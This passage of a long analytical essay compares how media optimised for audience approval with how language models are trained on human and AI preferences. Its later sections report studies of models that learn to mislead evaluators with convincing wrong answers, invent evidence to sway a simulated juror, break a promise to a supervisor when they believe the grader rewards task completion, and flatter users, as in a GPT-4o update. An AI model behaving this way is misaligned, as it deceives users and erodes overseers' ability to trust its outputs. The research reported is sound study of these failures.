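The plateau therefore came mostly from the way the program made new loops, so it isn't evidence that the listeners' choices had begun to harm the music. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, true quality eventually fell because the reward model stayed the same while the answers changed. DarwinTunes collected new ratings in every generation, which may be why appeal leveled off instead of falling.

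### Random changes and deliberate ones

Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, objected that real music changes frequently and in particular directions, rather than through rare, random mutations. People alter what they pass on toward patterns that are easier to learn or more attractive to them. They cite experiments in which people learned artificial languages from one another, and the languages acquired fundamental properties of real ones even though nobody selected the best versions.

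If this is right, musicians may be able to avoid the plateau, since a songwriter who borrows a good chord sequence can keep the features that make it work. But audience selection would then explain less of the improvement in real music, because musicians' own habits and tastes could produce some of it without selection. Leroi, MacCallum and colleagues (2012) argued in the title of their reply that the role of psychological bias "depends on the kind of culture". A later review, *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, concludes that research on musical change needs to consider the makers of music as well as its audience.

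A more basic limit is that DarwinTunes measured quality only by appeal and by two musical traits associated with appeal. Its eight-second loops were too short to test how composers develop their material. Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that many of the most important Western works depend on such development over much longer stretches of time. MacCallum agreed that "more pleasing is not the same as a Mahler symphony".

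The composer Joan Arnau Pàmies argues in New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism* that "pleasing" here reflects one musical tradition, and that some musicians and listeners value noise itself. The raters were also volunteers, and Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, suspected that many of them were fans of electronic dance music, which he thought the loops sounded like.

The experiment also began with random noise, which almost any consistent preference would improve. It therefore shows that audience selection can produce music people like, but not what the same selection would do to songs that skilled musicians had already written.

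### What viewers asked for and what they watched

Television allows a test on professionally made work, because researchers can compare what people say they value with what they choose to watch. *The People Look at Television* (1963), by the psychologist Gary Steiner, reports interviews with 2,427 American viewers in the spring of 1960. (A different Steiner, Peter, wrote the 1952 model of competing channels.) CBS paid for the survey, and researchers at Columbia University ran it.

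Viewers generally thought the programs were somewhat better than satisfactory. Their most serious misgivings were about their own habits, and many felt they wasted time watching. People with more education were more likely to say that television should provide more information.

To check these opinions against behavior, Steiner used a second group of 237 people in the New York area. Each had kept a diary of a week's viewing for a ratings company two to eight months before the interview. The interviewers didn't mention the diaries. New York had seven channels, so Steiner could find times when a serious program aired at the same time as light entertainment.

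An average week included 33 serious informational broadcasts, not counting regular news. The average viewer was watching television during about nine of them and chose the informational program 1.4 times, or 16% of the time. Steiner did the same calculation for serious drama and classical music:

| Viewers | Chose information | Chose serious drama or music |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% | 32% |
| Wanted more "food for thought" | 20% | 39% |
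| Thought there was enough or too much | 12% | 26% |
| College-educated | 22% | 50% |
| High school or less | 13% | 24% |

People who asked for more serious television watched more of it, but they usually chose something lighter. Viewers as a whole showed almost no preference for information, choosing it about as often as if they had picked one of seven channels at random (about 14%). When a serious informational program competed with a serious drama or concert, people who had ranked "more information" above "better entertainment" chose the information only 3% of the time.

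A lack of opportunity doesn't explain these choices. More than half of the informational programs aired on Sundays, when few people watched, but those who did watch chose information no more often than on other days. The New York series *Play of the Week* broadcast the same serious drama every day for a week. Only 21% of viewers saw it during their diary week, although nearly all the others watched another program during at least one of the broadcasts.

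Viewers may not have been hypocritical, and the schedule may not have been giving them what they wanted. Steiner thinks many of them were partly giving the answer they thought an educated person should give, but he also offers other explanations. Viewers may have wanted better informational programs than the ones available. They may also have thought that such programs were good for the country. They could hold that opinion without watching the programs themselves, just as people support better public schools for reasons other than their own benefit.

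The diaries also have limits. A husband and wife with one set couldn't watch different programs at the same time, so some entries record another person's choice. New York also offered more channels than most cities. If people made their diaries look more respectable than their real viewing, the gap between words and behavior was larger than the diaries suggest.

### Appreciation scores

Ratings only count viewers, so British broadcasters also collect appreciation scores, which record how good viewers thought a program was. The BBC averages marks out of ten from a panel. Windle and Landy, in *Measuring audience reaction in the UK*, explain that the practice grew out of a recognition that audience size isn't the only thing that matters. They add that if the two measures matched, there would be no point in collecting both continuously.

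How closely they agree depends on which programs researchers compare. Barwise, Ehrenberg and Goodhardt, in *Audience appreciation and audience size*, found that informational programs tend to have smaller audiences than entertainment but higher appreciation scores. Across the two types, the correlation between audience size and appreciation is therefore negative. Among programs of the same type it is positive but low. These made-up figures show how both can be true:

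| Program | Viewers (millions) | Appreciation (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy A | 10 | 72 |
| Comedy B | 5 | 69 |
| Documentary A | 3 | 79 |
| Documentary B | 1 | 76 |

A broadcaster choosing between the two comedies would keep the same one whether it went by audience size or appreciation. But if it could keep only two of the four programs, audience size would favor the comedies and appreciation would favor the documentaries. Selecting by audience size is therefore more likely to reduce the number of demanding programs than to replace good comedies with bad ones.

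The documentaries' higher scores don't prove that they are better programs. Barwise and colleagues suggest that people will watch a demanding program only if they find it especially interesting or enjoyable, so viewers who would have given it a low score are watching something else. If the comedy audience had to watch the documentaries, the documentaries' average score would probably fall. Windle and Landy also report that scores differ between demographic groups, so two programs can score differently partly because different people watched them.

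Small audiences don't usually consist of devoted fans either. Barwise and Ehrenberg (1987), in *The Liking and Viewing of Regular TV Series*, found that viewers of series with small audiences liked them somewhat less than viewers of popular series liked theirs. Liking scores for regular series were generally middling, because most viewers watched only some episodes and liking varied with how often people watched. The higher scores for popular series count against the idea, which Paul Klein's theory of the least objectionable program might suggest, that high ratings come mainly from programs nobody much likes.

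### Local news graded by professional standards

Audiences may like programs that experts consider poor. Between 1998 and 2002, the Project for Excellence in Journalism, a think tank affiliated with Columbia University's journalism school, studied whether this was true of American local television news. Its first report, Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 1998* (1999), reported that quality sells. For example, KARE in Minneapolis built its main newscast around a five- to six-minute report on a major issue and was steadily gaining viewers.

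For the study, local news professionals defined a good newscast as one that reflects the whole community, covers a broad range of topics, focuses on what is significant, includes several points of view and uses authoritative sources. Researchers scored each story on these features, gave presentation very little weight, and turned each station's total into a grade from A to F, according to Pew Research Center. They measured commercial success by whether a newscast's ratings had risen or fallen over three years.

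Of the stations with an A, 64% were gaining viewers, a higher share than for any other grade, according to Pew Research Center (2000). That result covered 146 stations over the first three years. The precision of the 64% figure depends on how many stations had an A. With 25, for example, chance alone could easily move it by almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

Saltzman, in *Local TV News*, pointed out that the study had also found the worst stations just as likely to succeed in the ratings as the best. If so, stations could attract viewers with either good or bad journalism. Most news directors were skeptical of the study, according to TV Technology's *News You Can Lose*.

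A later analysis by Belt and Just found that newscasts with higher quality scores had higher ratings in both the early and late evening, according to Pacific Standard's *Local News*. This held after adjusting for the popularity of the preceding show, the strength of the network, time slot, and market size. Total viewing of local news fell during these years, but the better newscasts held on to their audiences better.

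The study's own figures on ownership complicate the result. Pew Research Center's *Timeslot, Diversity, and Ratings* compares stations by the size of the company that owned them:

| Owner | A grade, early news | A grade, late news | Ratings rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest groups | 39% | 2% | 52% |
| 11th to 25th largest | 15% | 11% | 41% |
| Midsize groups | 26% | 11% | 27% |
| Small groups | 27% | 33% | 43% |

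The largest companies were the most likely to have rising ratings, although almost none of their late newscasts earned an A. They may have had more money for promotion, or less patience with newscasts that were losing viewers. The figures for small groups are less reliable because, judging by the percentages, they cover only about a dozen stations in each time slot.

Even a reliable link between quality and ratings wouldn't show that quality attracted the viewers. A station that is gaining viewers earns more from advertising and can hire more reporters, so higher ratings could also lead to better news. A company that owned many stations could test this more convincingly by improving the reporting at half of them, chosen at random. Another limitation is that the grades measure how well newscasts met professional standards, not how much viewers learned.

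The study is more useful as evidence against the claim that audiences force stations to lower their standards. Pew Research Center reports that in the study's second year, enterprise reporting, in which journalists pursue their own investigations, was declining sharply even though it could still build ratings. Many news directors also said they were producing thinner, cheaper news because they had to add programs while cutting budgets to meet profit demands (Pew Research Center, 2001). If news got worse at those stations, pressure to cut costs is a likelier explanation than close study of what viewers wanted.

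### A gap between measures, not a proven decline

None of this evidence shows that audience selection made music or television worse overall. Only DarwinTunes tracked the effects of selection from the start, and its loops became more appealing and then stayed about the same. Steiner's survey and the appreciation studies compared programs from the same period, and every station in the local-news study had relied on ratings for years.

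To detect a decline, researchers would need to apply the same standard to works from before and after an industry started selecting by audience size. They could ask people to rate old and new programs without knowing their dates, as MacCallum and colleagues did with the loops. But the old programs would have to be a random sample of everything broadcast at the time, because archives and reruns favor the best work of earlier decades, which would make almost any later period look worse.

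The evidence supports a narrower criticism of ratings, which is that a broadcaster that selects only by audience size tends to drop demanding programs, including some whose viewers value them more than viewers of the popular shows value those. In the made-up example, canceling both documentaries would remove the two best-liked programs, while the comedies' 15 million viewers would notice no change.

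## Models that win approval without being better

People who watch a comedy know whether they enjoyed it, but raters who compare two answers about tax law or computer code may not know which is right. Training rewards whatever convinces the rater, so a model can gain approval by giving wrong answers that look correct.

Suppose a rater properly checks an answer with probability c, and accepts a checked answer only if it is correct. The rater accepts an unchecked answer with probability v, which depends on how convincing it looks. If a share q of the answers are correct, the share that the rater accepts is

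qc + (1 − c)v

When c is 0.9, getting 10 more answers right in every 100 raises acceptance by 9 percentage points, while raising v by 10 points adds only 1. When c is 0.2, the extra correct answers add 2 points and the more convincing style adds 8. In that second case, training pushes the model mainly toward sounding right, especially if that is also easier to learn.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

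Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with experience of reading and question-answering were given the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Correct judgments earned higher pay.

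The researchers trained the story model against two different reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer:

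| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall acceptance rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but accuracy barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained story model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and people mistook wrong answers for right ones far less often.

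After such training, evaluators' acceptance of an answer is weaker evidence that it is correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct and evaluators accept 80% of those. If they also accept 46.7% of the wrong answers, 63% of the answers they accept are correct. That share falls to 53% if they accept 70.2% of the wrong answers.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the story experiments. The code cut each story to about a tenth of the average story's length, so the language model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward models scored its arguments without seeing the story. Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used Arena votes, with full stories and a model that could read them, and accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the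 other two experiments.

The original researchers replied that many developers also cut off long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated judges who have no time to read it. This reply justifies keeping the story from the reward model better than it justifies keeping it from the language model. A language model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by sounding right, so the story experiments provide little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The criticism applies less to the programming result, but the researchers' code also cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and the reward came from two tests instead of a model trained on human ratings.

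### Selling, campaigning and posting

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes the experiment closest to competing for an audience. El and Zou had two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom compared two messages, commented on them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred and, in one version, also to predict the comments.

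The table gives the results for the version with comments. A model that was no better than its untrained self would win 50% of contests against it. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were deceptive, meaning misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks:

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
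| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. It remained uncommon in all six. The widely quoted 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper's abstract combines results from different training runs. It gives a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the run with that gain, deceptive marketing rose only 5.7%.

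The deception that GPT-4o detected can't account for most of the extra wins. Training Llama added about 0.3 deceptive pitches per 100 but almost 6 wins per 100, so even if each of those pitches had turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only a small part of the gain. False claims probably spread alongside other changes that made the messages more appealing, because the audience saw only the messages and could not check their claims. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

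El and Zou checked one result with real people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The election and social media tasks had no similar check. Real buyers can read reviews, return a product and stop trusting the seller, while the simulated buyers judged each pitch once and never received the product.

### Persuading a simulated juror

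In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made false claims easier to identify by giving the model a fixed list of evidence. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. Small Qwen models acted as the prosecutor, and a larger one acted as a juror, giving the probability of a conviction after each of three rounds. The reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

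When the juror started at 10%, the 4-billion-parameter model raised the probability by 49 points before training and 86 points afterwards. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror to agree. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's view, so the models could have gained without cheating, but the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion.

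Some of the invented evidence may have been error rather than deliberate deception. As training continued, the models got worse at recognizing when a claim had no support in the evidence list, even when the researchers asked them about it outside the trial.

Wei and colleagues tried listing the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt, and having the models imitate honest arguments before reinforcement learning. Both reduced dishonest tactics at first, but the effect faded during training. Teaching the models to detect invented evidence made them almost perfect at detecting it but hardly changed how often they used it.

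It worked better to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic in a trial, so that a tactic increased the reward only if it raised the juror's probability by more than 30 points. This penalty cut the use of forbidden tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one, but the models' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. When the models first imitated honest arguments written by GPT-5.4 mini, the penalty cut forbidden tactics by 72% and 61%, and persuasiveness improved by 31% and 49%.

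The same large Qwen model played the juror, identified the tactics for the penalty and measured the final results. Part of the improvement could therefore come from wording that this model doesn't flag. Checking the results with human readers or an unrelated model would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Following the grader against the developer

A model that learns to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its output, may follow the grader even when the developer asks for something else. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by training models on invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.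 The researchers put this information in training documents because a model might suspect a test if it saw the information in a prompt.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

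| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

When the grader supposedly rewarded finishing, the odds of a broken promise rose about twofold for the early version and about 68-fold for the late version. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

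Højmark and colleagues also set the grader against other authorities on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model on average sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the model's choices changed much less during the run.

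This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about its grader. But the documents described a grader for code, and the tests were mostly coding tasks, so the results don't show that training on human ratings has the same effect.

### The GPT-4o update

People who ask about their own plans or opinions are more likely to approve of a flattering answer, because the answer is about them. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. The best-known case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on April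 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a signal with a small weight can change which answer scores highest. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 1. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total once user ratings have a weight above 0.2. OpenAI did not give its actual weights or report retraining the model without the user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown.

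Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model trained partly on those ratings would naturally do well. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. They disagreed with the users, as critics often disagree with audiences, and OpenAI went with the users.

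In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers, and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, reports that the GPT-5 system card describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy.

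### How sycophantic models are in 2026

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measures the balance of arguments a model gives. The two economists sent 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest money, and the choice the user was leaning toward. Another AI model then counted the arguments for and against that choice. All 102 models gave more arguments for it than against, on average. The imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

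A one-sided list of arguments can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions, some after talking to a chatbot. About 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the person's initial leaning. Yet people with opposite initial leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they had talked to the chatbot than when they hadn't. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

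When the economists told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the effect nearly disappeared. People could therefore correct for the usual amount of flattery but not fully for the extra amount. Participants also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that companies wouldn't gain users by making their models more flattering. But these were short conversations about laboratory decisions, so they don't show what happens when someone in distress talks to a chatbot every day.

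Simple tests may now miss the problem. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports testing four recent models with three kinds of sycophancy probe and two styles of prompt, and finding no sycophantic answers in 22 of the 24 combinations. But when one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, used ordinary step-by-step reasoning to answer open-ended requests for advice, it emotionally validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for human advisers. The advice test used only ten requests, so the exact figures mean little.

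### What preference training adds and improves

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, but few had compared models before and after it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did so with three small open models. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how often it flattered or shielded people who asked for advice. The table shows how much preference training changed each rate, in percentage points:

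| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Agreed with an opinion | Flattered or shielded the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| OLMo 3 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3 | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy increased in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Most of it came from ordinary text and supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

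These results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy, and in all three model families the preferred answers in the training data activated it more than the rejected ones did. Other AI models that had been through preference training wrote many of the supervised fine-tuning examples, so the smaller models may have acquired some effects of that training by imitation.

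Preference training also made two of the three models more likely to stand by a correct answer. In earlier studies, InstructGPT invented material about half as often as GPT-3 when it had to stick to a supplied text, and DPO made the larger Tülu 3 model more accurate on questions about common misconceptions. In the corrected story experiment, a reward model based on ordinary visitors' votes raised accuracy once it had access to the text.

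Chatbots can help people reach correct answers despite their sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The experiment doesn't show how much of that benefit came from preference training, because the chatbot's knowledge came largely from earlier training.

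## Where the comparison between media and models holds

Critics of preference training have compared it with the taste tests behind New Coke. In the early 1980s Pepsi was gaining on Coca-Cola, partly through blind tests in which people often preferred a sip of Pepsi. Coca-Cola developed a sweeter recipe that beat both Pepsi and the original Coke in similar tests, and launched it in 1985. Customers protested, and the company brought back the old recipe within months. The critics say a sip was a poor guide to how people would feel about a whole can, or about losing a familiar drink. Raters of language models also usually judge an answer only once, next to a competing answer. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects calls Chatbot Arena a "side-by-side blind taste test".

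In *chatgpt classic*, the economist Gans draws a different lesson. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, many users wanted the older GPT-4o back. Gans thinks they had spent a lot of time learning to work with the old model, so a sudden change hurt them even if the new one was better. If he's right, a longer taste test wouldn't have prevented the backlash, because people objected to the change itself. New Coke fits both explanations, so we can't tell from that case alone which is right.

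Music, film and television offer many more cases. To use them as evidence about language models, a critic has to defend four claims:

1. Media companies and AI developers both optimize a forecast of approval.
2. The forecast is imperfect.
3. Optimizing it made media more alike, rewarded surface cues or lowered quality.
4. Language models resemble media in whatever produced those effects.

### Testing the four claims

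Film studios clearly optimize for predicted approval when they reshoot an ending after a test screening. Television ratings count as a prediction only when a network uses them to choose its next programs. Developers optimize for predicted approval when they train a language model on the judgments of people or AI judges, but not when a program checks the model's answers.

There is strong evidence that audience forecasts and reward models both predict approval imperfectly. Even a good hit-song classifier predicts success for many more songs that fail than songs that become hits, and reward models can score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one.

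The claim about effects is the weakest of the four, though the evidence is stronger for some effects than for others. Einstein's index of program variety ended about where it had started, and no study shows that audience selection lowered quality overall. The radio mergers suggest that competition for the same listeners made stations more alike. The best evidence shows that producers exploited the measurements, using special programs for the sweeps and misspelled titles for weak nights.

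Language models closely resemble media in this last respect. A television network that misspells a show's title and a training run that adds needless lists both raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

The resemblance is much weaker for homogenization, because a language model can repeat itself even when it has no competitors. The radio evidence is therefore little help in judging whether preference training makes a model repetitive, though experiments on models show that it can.

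### Six differences that matter

Even where the comparison holds, the media record can be too alarming or too reassuring as a guide to language models:

| | Media | Language models | The media record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of optimization | A few choices or revisions | Up to thousands of updates | Too reassuring |
| Accuracy of the predictor | Weak before release | Near the level of agreement between raters, but lower for better answers | Too alarming early in training, too reassuring later |
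| Correction by the real audience | Viewers stop watching | Users may not notice an error | Mostly too reassuring |
| Competition and entry | New rivals can add variety | Rivals often give similar answers, but users can ask for others | Too reassuring about rivals, too alarming about choice |
| Audience fatigue | People switch to something else | Appeal can fade while attachment grows | Too reassuring |
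| Taste or truth | Mostly taste | Often truth | Too reassuring about harm, too alarming about remedies |

### How hard each side optimizes

Suppose a network tests eight pilots and airs the best one. Identifying one pilot out of eight takes three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. The formula for best-of-n sampling, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives a KL divergence of

ln 8 − 7/8 ≈ 1.2

Three bits equal about 2.1 on the same natural-logarithm scale. The KL divergence is smaller because it instead measures how far the mix of aired shows would differ from the mix of pilots if the network made this kind of choice many times.

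Training can move a language model much further. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports results for a small model that wrote summaries. Another AI model judged how often its summaries were better than human ones:

| Training | KL divergence | Beat the human summary |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 25.6% |
| Ordinary reward model, with a KL penalty | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary reward model, no penalty | 192.6 | 7.2% |
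| Cautious reward model, no penalty | 114.0 | 40.8% |

The researchers trained the cautious reward model to fit the comparison data while lowering its scores for the answers it rated highest in batches of 64. The result with this model shows that moving far from the starting model isn't always harmful. But with the ordinary reward model, training without a penalty made the summaries much worse than before.

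Larger models have also moved far from their starting points. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a KL divergence that was typically below 100. With the penalty weight of 0.001, even a divergence of 100 would lower the reward by only 0.1 points.

A network would have to choose from about 27,000 pilots to reach a divergence of 9.2 by selection alone, and from a 44-digit number of pilots to reach 100. These unrealistic figures show that training applies more pressure than a pilot test, but also that the two kinds of KL divergence are only roughly comparable.

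One reason is that divergence grows with the length of the answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each word fragment, so an average of 0.1 per fragment adds up to 10 over 100 fragments and 100 over 1,000.

Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve a similar improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods. Even within one method, divergence may not predict overoptimization. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe overoptimization in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but not in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion, despite similar divergences, though the researchers ran each only once.

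Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however many samples it draws. The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely, so 1.2 is a fair estimate for eight different pilots.

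That figure leaves out adaptation over time. Producers may design pilots to test well, and one year's hits influence the next year's pilots. Decades of selection could therefore change television much more than a single choice does. But few media companies have optimized for a fixed predictor's score as hard as a training run can, so their history provides little evidence about the effects of such strong optimization.

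### Accuracy and correction

Interiano and colleagues' song classifier and the InstructGPT reward model were both right about three-quarters of the time, but at different tasks. The classifier's test was much easier than a record label's job of finding a few hits among many songs. The reward model compares two answers to the same prompt, which is also what training requires. The comparison with hit-song prediction therefore makes reward models look less useful than they are.

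Reward models can become less accurate as the language model improves, because better answers are harder to tell apart. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, a reward model correctly judged 74% of comparisons between answers from early models, 70% between answers picked by best-of-n sampling, and 67% between answers from models trained with RLHF.

Developers can respond by collecting new ratings. The same researchers compared two training runs with identical settings and equally large datasets. One used only comparisons from the early models, while the other used a mixture that included comparisons from newer models. Raters clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which used a reward model in place of people, found that overoptimization decreased with each new round of ratings, but the gains began to level off after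 three rounds.

New ratings correct the reward model's errors but not the raters' own, so in this respect raters are still like a test audience. A network eventually learns how many people watch a show, and viewers know whether they enjoyed it, but chatbot users may never discover that an answer was wrong. They can be quick to notice an unpleasant manner, though. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, much faster than a network can replace a season of programs.

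### Competition, fatigue and truth

More companies don't guarantee more varied answers. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. Some of that similarity is unavoidable because the answers respond to the same request.

Competition may still encourage variety when users publish what the models write. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studied this with a mathematical model and with Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if no other player gives it. Stronger competition made the answers more varied, but still less varied than would have been best for the players as a group. Steiner's rival channels also offer too little variety when both show drama.

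Raghavan's argument applies only where similarity is a disadvantage, as it is for two companies with similar advertisements but not for two patients who get the same correct medical advice. Users can also ask a model for something different, which television viewers could never do with a program. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied.

Audience fatigue may be a weaker correction for chatbots than for television. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted a Llama model so that some people got a friendly, relationship-seeking version and others got a more reserved one. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale.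 By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, and about half of the change came from people rating the reserved versions higher than before. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed.

This supports the critics' reading of New Coke, since a single early rating would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness. But people who used the friendly versions also felt sadder when their conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. An attached user may keep coming back where a bored viewer would change the channel, so a developer that counts visits would see no sign of a problem.

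Media history understates the possible harm of training models on human approval. A popular song that critics dislike still gives its listeners what they wanted, but a convincing wrong answer about a medicine can hurt the person who liked it. However, a developer can sometimes check an answer against the facts and reward the model for being right, which a record label can't do with a song because its quality is a matter of taste.

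### Whether media history adds anything

A skeptic could object that media history is unnecessary, and for estimating the size of an effect, the objection is right. Researchers can measure the effect of preference training directly by testing a language model before and after it. Nobody can isolate the effect of ratings on television, because regulation, costs and cable were changing at the same time, so no figure from television should replace an experiment on a model.

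Most experiments are too short to show how people adapt. Stations built their schedules around the ratings sweeps for decades, and measured audiences for some radio stations fell when Arbitron replaced diaries with meters. A laboratory study in which viewers rated two programs would not have shown either of these effects.

Researchers have begun to study adaptation to chatbots directly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. By the end of a three-week study, participants were almost as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. When people could choose a chatbot's style, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice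 was better. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred less flattery, but they were making laboratory decisions, not seeking personal support.

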